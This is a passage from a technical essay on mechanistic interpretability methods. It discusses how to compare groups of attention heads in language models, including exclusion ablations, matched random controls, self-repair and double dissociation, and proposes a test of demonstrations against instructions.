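Because demonstration heads and instruction heads overlap, removing all of one group also removes part of the other. If the model then follows instructions less well, the shared heads alone may be responsible. Researchers who compare groups of heads within demonstration prompts face the same problem, and three studies show ways to handle it. These studies do not test instructions, but their methods would also work for comparing demonstration prompts with instruction prompts.

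### Induction heads and function vector heads

When "Japan" appears a second time in a list of countries and capitals, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time, "Tokyo", and copies it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) proposed these heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Function vector heads are rival candidates. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt) compares the two groups on 45 tasks in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

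They measure induction on text that contains no task at all. They repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and add up the attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token it should predict:

induction score = Σ attention from r′(i) to r(i+1), summed over i = 1 to 50

Here r(i) is a token in the first copy and r′(i) is the same token in the second. They average the sum over 1,000 random sequences and normalize it to lie between 0 and 1. The function vector score is the mean CIE with shuffled labels.

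In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores. In the other five, the two lists of top heads shared 5 to 15 per cent of their members, which is one to three heads out of 20 in a model with 1,024. Yet the scores are clearly related. In most models, the heads on one list ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Comparing short lists can miss such a relation, since two random lists of 20 heads out of 1,024 share no heads about two-thirds of the time.

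The relation between induction heads and function vector heads seems to arise during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models from the Pythia family through 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined, but no function vector head turned into an induction head.

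### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads by one score or the other and removed the top 1 to 20 per cent, replacing each removed head's output with its average over the tasks. They then measured accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to test the ablations, which guards against circular selection.

The first experiment didn't account for heads that belonged to both groups. Removing function vector heads did the most harm, but removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random ones. The two effects converged as the number of removed heads grew. Longer lists have more heads in common, so the effects would converge even if only one group mattered, and these results don't establish that both do.

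They therefore repeated the experiment with exclusion. To remove n induction heads, they chose the n heads with the highest induction scores among those outside the top 2 per cent for function vectors. When removing function vector heads, they excluded the top 2 per cent of induction heads in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary ablation removes the 51 heads with the highest induction scores from a model with 1,024 heads, and that eight of them are also among the top 20 function vector heads. With exclusion, the researcher keeps those eight and removes the next eight eligible heads on the induction list instead. The ablation still removes 51 heads, but all 20 function vector heads stay in place.

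When the top function vector heads were spared, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two ablations widened with model size. Most of the harm first attributed to induction heads therefore seems to have come from heads that ranked high on both scores. In the smallest model, however, removing either group had similar effects.

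The exclusion is only partial, because a head just outside the top 2 per cent can still have a high score. This strengthens the result for induction heads, because the removed heads probably included some with fairly high function vector scores, yet removing them did no more damage than removing random heads. It leaves a little doubt about function vector heads, because the removed heads may also do some copying. But the loss of copying is unlikely to have caused the damage if removing stronger copying heads has no special effect.

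A larger reservation is that the two scores measure different things. The function vector score measures how much a head raises the probability of the correct answer after demonstrations, while the induction score measures where a head attends in random text. Heads selected for helping on 26 tasks are likely to help on 19 similar ones, so the function vector heads started with an advantage. Comparing demonstration heads with instruction heads would be fairer, because both groups are selected with the same type of score.

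### A measure that reverses the order

Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which is the model's prediction error at the 50th token of an ordinary text minus its error at the 500th. This shows how much the model benefits from a longer context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank in larger models.

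So function vector heads matter more for accuracy with demonstrations, and induction heads matter more for the benefit of a long context. Scores that cross in this way rule out a single underlying quantity, such as the general health of the network, only if neither measure improves when that quantity declines. The benefit of a long context can improve in that case. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues report that removing most heads other than induction heads increased this benefit. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text helps more, and the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens grows.

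The reversal is therefore weak evidence for two separate abilities. It does support Yin and Steinhardt's point that researchers had used the name "in-context learning" for two measures that behave differently.

### Heads that find the labels and heads that choose among them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) separate heads for task recognition from heads for task learning by designing a different score for each. (A different team studied lexical task heads.) They take this distinction from Pan and colleagues but define it more narrowly. Task recognition is knowing which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning is knowing which of them fits the text. They tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. The results below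 are for the 8B Llama 3 model unless another is named.

Both scores use the stored vectors u(w) that the logit lens compares with a head's output. The vectors for the labels span a small region of the residual stream, and P is the operation that keeps only the part of an output lying in that region:

recognition score = length of P a(ℓ,j)

learning score = mean of a(ℓ,j) · [u(y) − u(y′)] over the wrong labels y′, divided by the recognition score

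where y is the correct label. The recognition score measures how much the head writes about the labels at all. The learning score measures how far the part it writes about the labels favours the correct one. Here are four invented heads for a review whose correct label is "positive", with label vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other:

| Head | Push towards "positive" | Push towards "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
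|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.58 | 1.37 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| D | 3 | −3 | 4.24 | 1.41 |

Head A makes both labels more likely, while B favors one of them by a small but clear margin. Yang, Cho and Inoue add up the scores over 50 prompts, so B ranks high for learning only if it switches to "negative" when that is correct. One weakness of the recognition score is that it measures only length, not sign, so head C scores as high as A even though it suppresses both labels. Head D scores high on both recognition and learning, so the definitions alone do not keep the groups separate. In the real models, the two groups overlapped little.

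Subtracting the wrong labels in the learning score matters because some heads, like A, raise every label. Such a head also scores high on a simpler measure that counts only how much it raises the correct label. When Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the "learning heads" found with this simpler score, the model did not fall back to guessing among the labels, and most of those heads were recognition heads.

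They then ranked the model's 1,024 heads by each of their own scores and removed the top 3 per cent, about 31 heads, each time. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from outside both groups. They measured accuracy and the share of valid answers, those in the label set whether or not they are correct. Removing recognition heads cut the share of valid answers from nearly 100 to about 20 per cent, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent but the share of valid answers by only about 10 per cent. A model that guessed at random among valid labels would be right 40.48 per cent of the time on average across the seven datasets, because four have two labels, two have three and one has six.

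Yang, Cho and Inoue found that removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. This appears to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the two studies define induction heads differently. Yang, Cho and Inoue count heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the labels in the demonstrations, which function vector heads also do. They also did not exclude heads that ranked high on both lists, so their ablation may have removed the heads that Yin and Steinhardt deliberately left in place.

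### Why accuracy and valid answers cannot cross

A correct answer is always a valid one, so accuracy can never exceed the share of valid answers. This limits what the experiment can show. Suppose that the intact model is right 75 per cent of the time and that removing learning heads costs it 30 percentage points:

| Heads removed | Valid answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% | 75% |
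| Learning heads | about 90% | 45% |
| Recognition heads | about 20% | at most 20% |

Removing the learning heads reduces accuracy more than the share of valid answers, which is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require an ablation that impairs the model's knowledge of the labels but not its ability to choose correctly among them, and these measures cannot detect that. Removing the recognition heads reduces both measures more, so differences in the severity of damage could explain the whole table. Mild damage would impair the choice between labels, and severe damage would also impair knowledge of the labels themselves.

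Comparing the sizes of the two drops is not useful, because valid answers fall by about 80 points, while accuracy can fall by at most 75 in this example. The recognition heads would therefore seem to matter more for recognition than for accuracy, however badly the model chose its answers.

One can remove the constraint by splitting accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

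If 20 per cent of the answers remain valid and 15 per cent of all answers are correct, the model is right in 75 per cent of the valid cases, as often as before. Removing the heads would then have impaired recognition but not the choice among valid answers. If only 8 per cent of all answers are correct instead, accuracy among the valid ones is 40 per cent, close to chance, and both abilities would have been impaired. Accuracy among valid answers is still an imperfect measure, because the prompts that still get a valid answer may be the easy ones.

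A better option compares the probabilities of the labels directly, whatever answer the model prefers overall. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, do this for tasks with two labels:

margin = log P(correct label) − log P(other label)

A margin of 2 nats means that the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other label. If both labels become a hundred times less likely, the margin stays the same. Measuring both the margin and the labels' total probability would therefore distinguish a failure to favor the correct label from a failure to answer with either label.

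Yang, Cho and Inoue also ran an experiment in which the scores could cross, adding the heads' average outputs to prompts without examples instead of removing the heads. The outputs of recognition heads helped much more with classification than those of learning heads. When the task was to write short film reviews with a given sentiment, a language model judge gave higher ratings to reviews produced with the outputs of learning heads. This crossing supports the idea that the two groups have different functions, but it did not appear in every model. In the two Qwen models, both sets of outputs worked equally well for classification, and in the Yi model, adding outputs produced worse reviews than no intervention.

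### Scrambled texts and replaced labels

Damaging the prompt can also test what a group of heads does. If an ingredient of the prompt is already missing, removing the heads that process it should make no further difference. Yang, Cho and Inoue used two kinds of damage:

- They scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts but kept the labels, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI" and still had the label "positive". The examples no longer show which label goes with which kind of text.
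- They kept the texts but replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". The examples still show a mapping, but to a new set of labels.

When the texts were scrambled, removing learning heads barely affected performance, but removing recognition heads still ruined it. Removing recognition heads had little effect when the labels were replaced, while removing learning heads did about as much harm as usual. Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that the two groups work largely independently.

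A floor effect could explain why removing the learning heads had no effect. If scrambling leaves the model guessing among valid labels, accuracy is already near 40 per cent, and removing heads that only help it choose among those labels cannot lower accuracy further, even if the heads are still active under scrambling. Removing recognition heads can lower it, because an answer outside the label set is always wrong. The test shows that the learning heads contribute little to recognition, since removing them would otherwise have pushed accuracy below the guessing level.

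A model may still beat chance when the texts are scrambled, because the query is intact and the model may be able to infer the task from the words "positive" and "negative". Pan and colleagues' models beat chance even with random labels. Reporting the margin above chance would show whether the learning heads still affect the choice after scrambling.

Another test, with swapped labels, partly avoids the problem. Yang, Cho and Inoue labelled favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", and made similar changes in the other datasets. Removing learning heads then raised accuracy, while removing recognition heads still brought it close to zero. A floor effect cannot explain this rise, so the learning heads must have been influencing the choice. However, the rise is not very specific evidence, because if swapping the labels puts accuracy below chance, any damage that makes the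 model guess will raise it.

The result for replaced labels has a different weakness. Yang, Cho and Inoue explain it by saying that the heads for the old labels have no function once the label set changes. But in the three Llama models, when they removed the recognition heads found with film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", accuracy and the share of valid answers fell almost to zero on a dataset with the labels "true" and "false". Heads that matter for "true" and "false" but not for 0 and 1 are not tied to one set of labels. Perhaps they handle labels that are words, and other heads handle digits.

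Another experiment suggests that recognition heads are needed across tasks. The prompts combined two tasks, as in "France, big → Paris, small", where the model names a capital and then gives an antonym. Removing the learning heads for one task hardly affected the other task, but removing the recognition heads for one task harmed both. The recognition heads may track possible answers in many tasks, as Yang, Cho and Inoue believe, or the model may need them to produce nearly any answer. Li and Subramani found the same ambiguity in task circuits.

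### Random heads from the same layers

The recognition heads lie significantly deeper in the network than the learning heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue choose their random control heads from outside both groups but do not match them for depth, so part of any difference between either group and the control heads could be due to depth.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) selects the top 2 per cent of induction heads within each layer and compares them with the same number of random heads from that layer, so the two groups are matched by layer. The drawback is that the selected group includes heads from layers where no head is strongly inductive, and may leave out strong heads from layers that have many.

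Gao and Gao chose groups of heads by function and then drew random heads from the same layers. They studied the base models Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to sort sentences into two classes with labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning comes only from the demonstrations. They explicitly excluded instructions from the scope of their work.

In their account, about 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers look for labels whose stored class matches the query and copy them. A third group, which they call "brakes", works against the most recent label. Removing the brakes nearly triples the margin and biases the model towards that label.

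In the same-layer control, removing six writer heads did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers. Six writers were too few to show a difference because their effect is spread across many heads. When Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of the top 20 writers together, these carried 64 to 92 per cent of the effect of changing a sentence's class, though no single head carried more than 5 per cent.

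When the group is large, a random set of heads drawn from the same layers can include many of the group's own heads, which would make the control understate the group's importance. For example, if all 90 reader heads in Qwen3 were in layers 21 to 29, they would make up nearly a third of the 288 heads there. Yang, Cho and Inoue exclude the group from the random draw, which solves this as long as enough other heads remain in the same layers.

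### Confirming the groups on fresh prompts

Gao and Gao select each group of heads on one set of prompts and confirm it on a new set drawn with a different random seed. Their main results come from the new prompts, so the heads are not tested on the same prompts used to select them.

The new prompts come from the same pools of sentences and labels, so this procedure controls for sampling noise but not for peculiarities of the task or the layout. The 19 separate tasks in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* are a harder test in that respect. An experiment can include both checks by drawing new prompts for the original tasks and adding tasks that were not used to select the heads.

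Gao and Gao also check that their interventions measure the effect of a sentence's class rather than its wording. On prompts with six demonstrations, replacing one sentence with a sentence from the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, while replacing it with one of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. An equivalent test for instructions would replace "Map a country to its capital city" with another wording of the same request, and then with an instruction for a different task.

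### The experiment that would test instructions

A researcher would first run Davidson and colleagues' two searches, one with demonstrations and one with instructions, on about half of the tasks. In the 3B Llama model, their two lists of 20 heads have seven in common, leaving 13 found only with demonstrations and 13 found only with instructions. The researcher would leave the shared heads in place and continue down each ranking until each list again had 20 heads. Varying the exclusion from the top 20 to perhaps the top 35 heads on the other list would show whether the result depends on heads just beyond the cut-off. The researcher would remove the seven shared heads in a separate run.

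The average that replaces a head's output should cover many tasks and include both kinds of prompt in equal numbers. An average over only capitals prompts would still contain the information that the task is to name a capital, so the ablation would fail to remove that information.

Each group would then need random groups of the same size, with the same number of heads in each layer and no member from either list. The researcher would test all of them on fresh prompts from the remaining tasks, once with demonstrations and once with an instruction. If S is the mean log-probability of the correct answer, the harm from an ablation would be

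relative loss = (S intact − S after removal) / (S intact − S with an uninformative prompt)

with shuffled examples as the uninformative prompt for demonstrations and a meaningless instruction for instructions. A relative loss of 1 means that the ablation does as much harm as taking the task information out of the prompt. Anything well above 1 points to damage of another kind. Running the same ablations on the uninformative prompts would help measure such damage, and log-probabilities would leave room for a further drop where accuracy has reached its floor.

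If a model uses separate mechanisms for demonstrations and instructions, removing the demonstration-only heads should do more harm than removing the instruction-only heads when the prompt contains demonstrations, and less harm when it contains an instruction. This reversal should also appear in the raw log-probabilities, so that it does not depend on how the researcher scales the loss. If the model instead relies mainly on the shared heads for both kinds of prompt, removing them should hurt performance on both, while removing either of the other two groups should do little more damage than removing random heads. That would resemble what Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads once they excluded the overlap.

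The result for instructions could depend on how many heads are removed. If instruction information is as diffuse as Davidson and colleagues suspect, removing 20 heads may have no clear effect. The researcher would have to remove increasing numbers of heads, from 1 to 20 per cent of the model's heads, and compare each step with removing matched random groups. If removing instruction-only heads never did more harm than removing random ones, the instruction-only heads might be unnecessary, or other heads might be compensating for their loss.

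## What these controls can and cannot show about mechanism

Each control holds some property of the prompt or the network fixed, which rules out one explanation of a result but usually leaves others open.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Inputs, labels and layout of the examples | The head responds to any list of examples | The head may pass on only the type of answer and score near zero |
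| Matched meaningless instructions | Length and predictability of the text | The head responds to length or surprise | The head may register that there is a task without identifying it |
| Doubled vector | Roughly the strength of the intervention | Adding two vectors helps only because the push is stronger | The vectors may differ even where doubling works as well |
| Swapped heads and activations | The task and the number of heads | The two lists differ only through sampling noise | One kind of prompt may produce stronger signals in any head |
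| Base and post-trained versions | The prompts | The heads' effects depend only on the prompt | Post-training changes weights everywhere |
| Gates tested on a new task | The gate settings | The gates themselves specify the task | The gates may separate two layouts |
| Outputs taken from a related task | The heads and the receiving prompts | Any strong signal in these heads would help | Amplified outputs may exaggerate the heads' normal role |
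| New layout for the demonstrations | The use of examples | Lists differ only when instructions replace examples | The new layout may also change the task |
| Ablation with exclusion | The top heads of the other group | Heads on both lists cause all the damage | Heads just below the cut-off may matter |
| Random heads from the same layers | Number and depth of the heads | Removing any heads at that depth does equal harm | The model may need the selected heads for almost everything |
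| Fresh prompts or tasks | The list of heads | The result comes from noise in the selection | The result may depend on the layout |

Other difficulties affect most of these controls at once, because they come from the way researchers remove, choose and compare heads.

### Later layers that compensate

Backup heads, which partly replace the heads that an experimenter disables, are one case of a wider effect that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described in *The Hydra Effect*. When they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later one often contributed more to the answer. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families also compensate for the removal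 of single heads. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

Part of this compensation happens automatically, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final step. If removing a head makes the stream a tenth smaller, the rescaling enlarges every remaining contribution by about 11 per cent.

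Researchers can measure the compensation by removing a head twice. In one run they hold all later components at their original outputs, which gives the direct loss. In the other they let those components respond, which gives the total loss. Then

share repaired = 1 − total loss / direct loss

If removing a head would directly lower the correct answer's log-probability by 2 nats but the total drop is 0.6 nats, later components have compensated for 70 per cent of the direct effect.

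Compensation could distort a comparison of demonstrations and instructions if there is more of it with one than with the other. Suppose a group of heads directly contributes 2 nats with both kinds of prompt. If later layers compensate for 20 per cent of the loss with demonstrations and 70 per cent with instructions, the measured effect of removing the group is 1.6 nats with demonstrations and 0.6 with instructions. The heads would look like demonstration heads even though they contribute equally with both. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many heads carry instruction information, which would leave more of them available to compensate.

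A researcher can prevent a mechanism from developing during training instead of removing heads from a finished model. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch with a loss that gave little reward for copying. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, they excluded the second token of the repeated pair from the loss, which left out 31.7 per cent of the tokens.

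Leaving so many tokens out of the training signal might weaken copying regardless of which tokens are left out. A comparison model was therefore trained with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 training steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the model trained without the copyable tokens.

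The model with weak copying still learned from demonstrations. At the end of training, it averaged 19.5 per cent on 34 tasks whose answers must be produced without copying from the prompt, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When no example had the same answer as the query, the model with weak copying scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model scored 15.1 per cent. Function vector heads also developed in the model with weak copying and remained important for these tasks.

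*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads. The new result suggests that strong copying is not a necessary first stage. However, a model that never learned to copy well may have learned a different solution, so we can't tell from this experiment which heads the ordinary model relies on. The main comparison also used one training run per condition, and accuracy was low throughout.

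### Heads that work against the group

Removing a group of heads measures their combined effect, so opposite effects within the group can cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for heads with opposing effects in base models from the Pythia family. Each prompt contained four examples, each a pair of digits labeled A or B, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. The hidden rule might be that the digits add up to more than 7 in the "hierarchical" task, or that their sum is divisible by 3 in the "modular" task.

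Wang estimated how far each head pushes the model towards the correct label, and then measured the head's direct effect on pairs of prompts with the same query but different hidden rules. "Writers" account for at least 5 per cent of the resulting change in the margin (the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one), and push towards the correct label. "Cancellers" account for at least 5 per cent in the opposite direction.

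The next step was to set both groups to zero on 500 new pairs of prompts. The table shows the change in the margin, in nats. Wang does not report the column of sums.

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Sum of the two changes | Both groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
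| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

In the smallest model, removing all 14 writers and cancellers for the hierarchical task leaves the margin unchanged, even though their separate effects are about a quarter of a nat in each direction. A researcher who tested only the combined group would wrongly conclude that these heads don't matter.

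Wang treats the weaker effect of joint removal as the main evidence for two populations, because the opposite signs follow from how the heads were sorted. But the last two columns differ by at most 0.09 nats, so joint removal mostly adds a positive change to a negative one, and that alone would make its effect weaker. The new prompts provide better evidence, because the signs found earlier reappeared in every row, which noise in the original scores would not have produced.

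The table also suggests that the cancellers do more than react to the writers. With the writers already removed, removing the cancellers still raises the margin by 0.11 to 0.25 nats (the last column minus the first). If the cancellers only reacted to the writers, removing them at that point would make no difference.

One version of the paper also reports a sign-shuffle test, which keeps the same heads but randomly reassigns the labels "writer" and "canceller" 10,000 times. In five of the six rows, the real difference between the two groups was larger than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled differences. The exception was the modular task with the 1.4B model, where the p-value was 0.104.

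This test shows that the names predict the heads' effects, but not that the heads form two distinct populations. Suppose eight heads have evenly spaced effects of 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. There are 70 ways to give four heads one name and four the other, and only two of them produce a difference between the groups as large as the one from naming the heads by sign. Heads from a single continuous population could therefore pass the test with a p-value of about 0.03.

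Other measurements are stronger evidence that writers and cancellers differ in function. At the last token, writers give 34 to 52 per cent of their attention to the labels in the examples. Cancellers give the labels 9 to 17 percentage points less, and attend more to the punctuation that separates the examples. The average directions in which the two groups write are also nearly at right angles.

A head's role can change with the task. The strongest canceller in the smallest model worked against the correct answer in both digit tasks, helped with antonyms, and had no clear effect with countries and capitals. Averaging a head's scores over many tasks, as Davidson and colleagues do, could therefore make real contributions with opposite signs cancel out.

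Wang's criticism applies most directly to rankings that ignore the sign of a head's effect. In the hierarchical task, the 20 heads with the largest absolute ablation effects included 9 of the 14 cancellers across the three models but only one of the 27 writers. In the modular task, the top 20 included one of 13 cancellers and 16 of 27 writers. Todd and colleagues choose heads with the highest signed scores, so heads whose overall effect is harmful should fall to the bottom of their list. But a head with a harmful direct effect may still rank high if it has a helpful effect through later layers.

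The training experiment by Şahin and colleagues also shows that heads with the same label can have opposite effects. They selected ten heads in each model for attending to the token that should come next in a repeated sequence. In the model whose training did little to encourage copying, six of the ten made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. The induction score measures only where a head attends, so a head with a high score can still suppress the correct token.

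### What takes the place of a head's output

In Wang's smallest model, the result of removing both groups also depends on what replaces their output. Setting the output to zero leaves the margin in the hierarchical task at 0.00, but replacing it with its average over the task's prompts lowers the margin by 0.17. The first result would suggest that the combined group is unnecessary, and the second that it contributes.

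The difference between the methods varies, so one cannot correct for it. For the modular task in the 1B model, removing the writers worsens performance by 0.99 nats with zeros and 0.40 with averages. For the hierarchical task in the smallest model, it worsens performance by 0.25 with zeros and 0.34 with averages. With averages, the sum of the separate effects is also a worse estimate of the harm from removing both groups, and it is too low in five of the six cases.

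Replacing a head's output with its average over prompts keeps the constant part, which zeroing removes, but shrinks the part that varies between prompts. If a head writes one of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, their average has length 0.71, and with 100 such vectors the average has length 0.1. The replacement may therefore be a vector that the head never writes on a real prompt.

Resampling avoids this problem by replacing the head's output with its output from another prompt. The inserted vector has a realistic size and direction, but it may carry false information. If it comes from an antonym prompt, the model may fail to name the capital because the head now signals "opposite". The loss would then reflect both the missing information and the effect of the wrong task. Using a prompt without a task reduces that effect, although such a prompt can be unusual in other ways.

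Another possible replacement is the output that one would expect from the words in the prompt alone. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average a head's attention between pairs of word types over a large body of text. For a new prompt X that ends in a token of type s, they predict the head's output as

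ẑ(X) = Σ Â(s,t,X) × μ(t), summed over the word types t in the prompt

where Â(s,t,X) is the predicted attention to words of type t and μ(t) is what the head typically reads from them. The order of the words has no influence on the prediction. Exchanging the capitals among the examples should therefore leave ẑ(X) unchanged, so this "mean field" also removes the information that label shuffling removes, without adding false pairs to the prompt.

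Replacing every head with this prediction raised the loss most when the answer depended on the examples. GPT-2's loss rose by 9.90 on prompts with five examples and by 2.36 on ordinary text, but fell by 0.82 on random tokens. Gemma 2 (2B)'s loss rose by 18.02, 2.36 and 2.00 respectively. The increase on random tokens shows that the replacement also disturbs Gemma in ways unrelated to learning from the prompt, since a random sequence contains no pattern to learn. These figures come from replacing all heads at once, so a researcher would still have to test the method on small groups of heads.

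Unlike learned gates, an intervention at only the last token misses heads that act earlier, such as one that processes the words "capital city" before the query begins. But removing heads at every token may also prevent the model from processing the word "Egypt". Ablating the heads separately at the task description, the query and the last token would show which step depends on them.

### Random heads are not neutral

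In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle. They measured the probability that the model would continue with the word that had followed the first occurrence. Removing random heads often strengthened this behaviour instead of weakening it.

Removing 100 induction heads generally reduced this probability where it had been high. Removing 100 random heads increased it in every model except the base version of Gemma 2. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally counteract this kind of copying, so the model copies more without them. They chose the random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, which would make opposing heads more common in the control group.

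The apparent effect of removing induction heads depends on whether the result is compared with the intact model or with a model missing random heads. With invented numbers, suppose the measured probability is 4 per cent in the intact model, 2 per cent without the induction heads and 6 per cent without the random ones. Removing the induction heads lowers the probability by 2 percentage points from the intact model, but the difference from the random ablation is 4 points. Reporting only the second comparison would double the apparent effect. Researchers should report both, along with the spread over many random draws of heads.

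### How the selection rule shapes the list

The mean field can also serve to choose heads. Adler and colleagues measure how far a head's real output z departs from the prediction:

deviation = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

A deviation of 0 means the two vectors point the same way. Averaged over all heads in GPT-2, the deviation was 0.37 on prompts with five examples and 0.29 on random tokens. In Gemma, the figures were 0.50 and 0.41. The differences are modest, but in both models the deviation was larger when the prompt contained something to learn.

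Adler and colleagues report that function vectors from heads with a large deviation transfer tasks about as accurately as those from the causal search. Selecting heads by deviation needs only one forward pass, while the causal search needs a separate intervention for every head.

Pham and colleagues' two methods reach similar accuracy but choose mostly different heads, so similar accuracy does not show that two methods choose the same heads.

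The closest comparison with known heads comes from GPT-2, where earlier researchers had described many heads in detail. Adler and colleagues ranked its 144 heads by their average deviation over ordinary text. The top 20 included three of the four known induction heads and five of the 11 known "name movers", which copy a name from earlier in a sentence into the answer. A random list of 20 would include about 0.6 induction heads and 1.5 name movers on average. Five other heads in the top 20 carry information about a token's position in the text, so a large deviation does not necessarily mean that a head carries a task. The ranking could differ on prompts with demonstrations.

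The method requires no uninformative baseline, so a difference between baselines could not distort the two lists of heads when researchers compare demonstrations with instructions. They could compute the deviation by the same rule on both kinds of prompt and see whether the lists share more heads than the four or seven from the causal search. They would then have to test the heads by ablation, because the deviation does not measure any effect on the answer.

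### Double dissociation without separate modules

A double dissociation with crossing scores rules out a single underlying resource, but it does not establish that there are two separate mechanisms. Plaut (1995) gave a counterexample in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, using a small artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to a rough meaning, and a set of "clean-up" connections adjusted this towards the meaning of a known word.

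Concrete words such as "desk" had richer meanings in this network than abstract words such as "truth", so they benefited more from the clean-up. Damage to the connections from the letters impaired abstract words more, because the clean-up could still correct many concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more. Yet both kinds of word used all the connections, so no part of the network was dedicated to either.

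Bullinaria and Chater (1995) doubted that this result would extend to larger systems. In *Connectionist Modelling: Implications for Cognitive Neuropsychology*, they damaged small networks that had learned two tasks. They argued that double dissociations without modules tend to be products of small size, because a few connections in a small network can matter a great deal by chance. Coltheart and Davies (2003) defended the method differently in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology*. They argued that a double dissociation does not prove that modules exist, but that separate modules may still be the best available explanation.

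Language models are large, which weakens the worry about chance. But a single group of 20 heads, or a setting of the gates that an algorithm found by searching for a separation, can still be an unusual place to cause damage. A graded difference like the one in Plaut's network is also easy to imagine. Suppose heads in group X collect evidence about the task and heads in group Y strengthen the resulting signal. Demonstrations might depend more on X because the evidence is scattered, and instructions more on Y because the signal is weak. With invented numbers, the losses in nats could be:

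| Heads removed | Loss with demonstrations | Loss with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Group Y | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Matched random heads | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ablating one group of heads harms performance more on demonstration prompts, and ablating the other harms it more on instruction prompts, but both groups contribute to both. Even the smaller losses are well above those from ablating random heads, whereas they would be close to 0.1 if the mechanisms were separate. Researchers should therefore test whether an ablation spares the other ability altogether, as well as whether it harms one ability more. Even that test can miss a real loss if later layers compensate for the ablation.

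### When a search finds nothing in common

Davidson and colleagues looked for a common representation in the summed average outputs of 20 heads. This method could miss a common representation that is in an MLP, spread over hundreds of heads, or present only in a few directions of a residual stream that otherwise reflects the layout of the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues used a different search in one of the same models and found far more overlap in its lexical task heads.

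A negative result is stronger evidence when the same method succeeds on a case with a known answer. Two wordings of the same instruction, for example, should produce a shared representation if any two prompts do. If the method finds little overlap between them, then finding little overlap between demonstrations and instructions is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Researchers could also plant a shared signal by adding the same weak vector to the outputs of a few attention heads on both kinds of prompt. Repeating this at different strengths would show how strong a shared signal must be for the method to detect it.

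### A stronger test of demonstrations against instructions

The ablation experiment that leaves shared heads in place would show whether each kind of prompt needs heads of its own. But it uses only one layout for each kind of prompt, and it would not show whether those heads lead to the same signal. The following design addresses both gaps.

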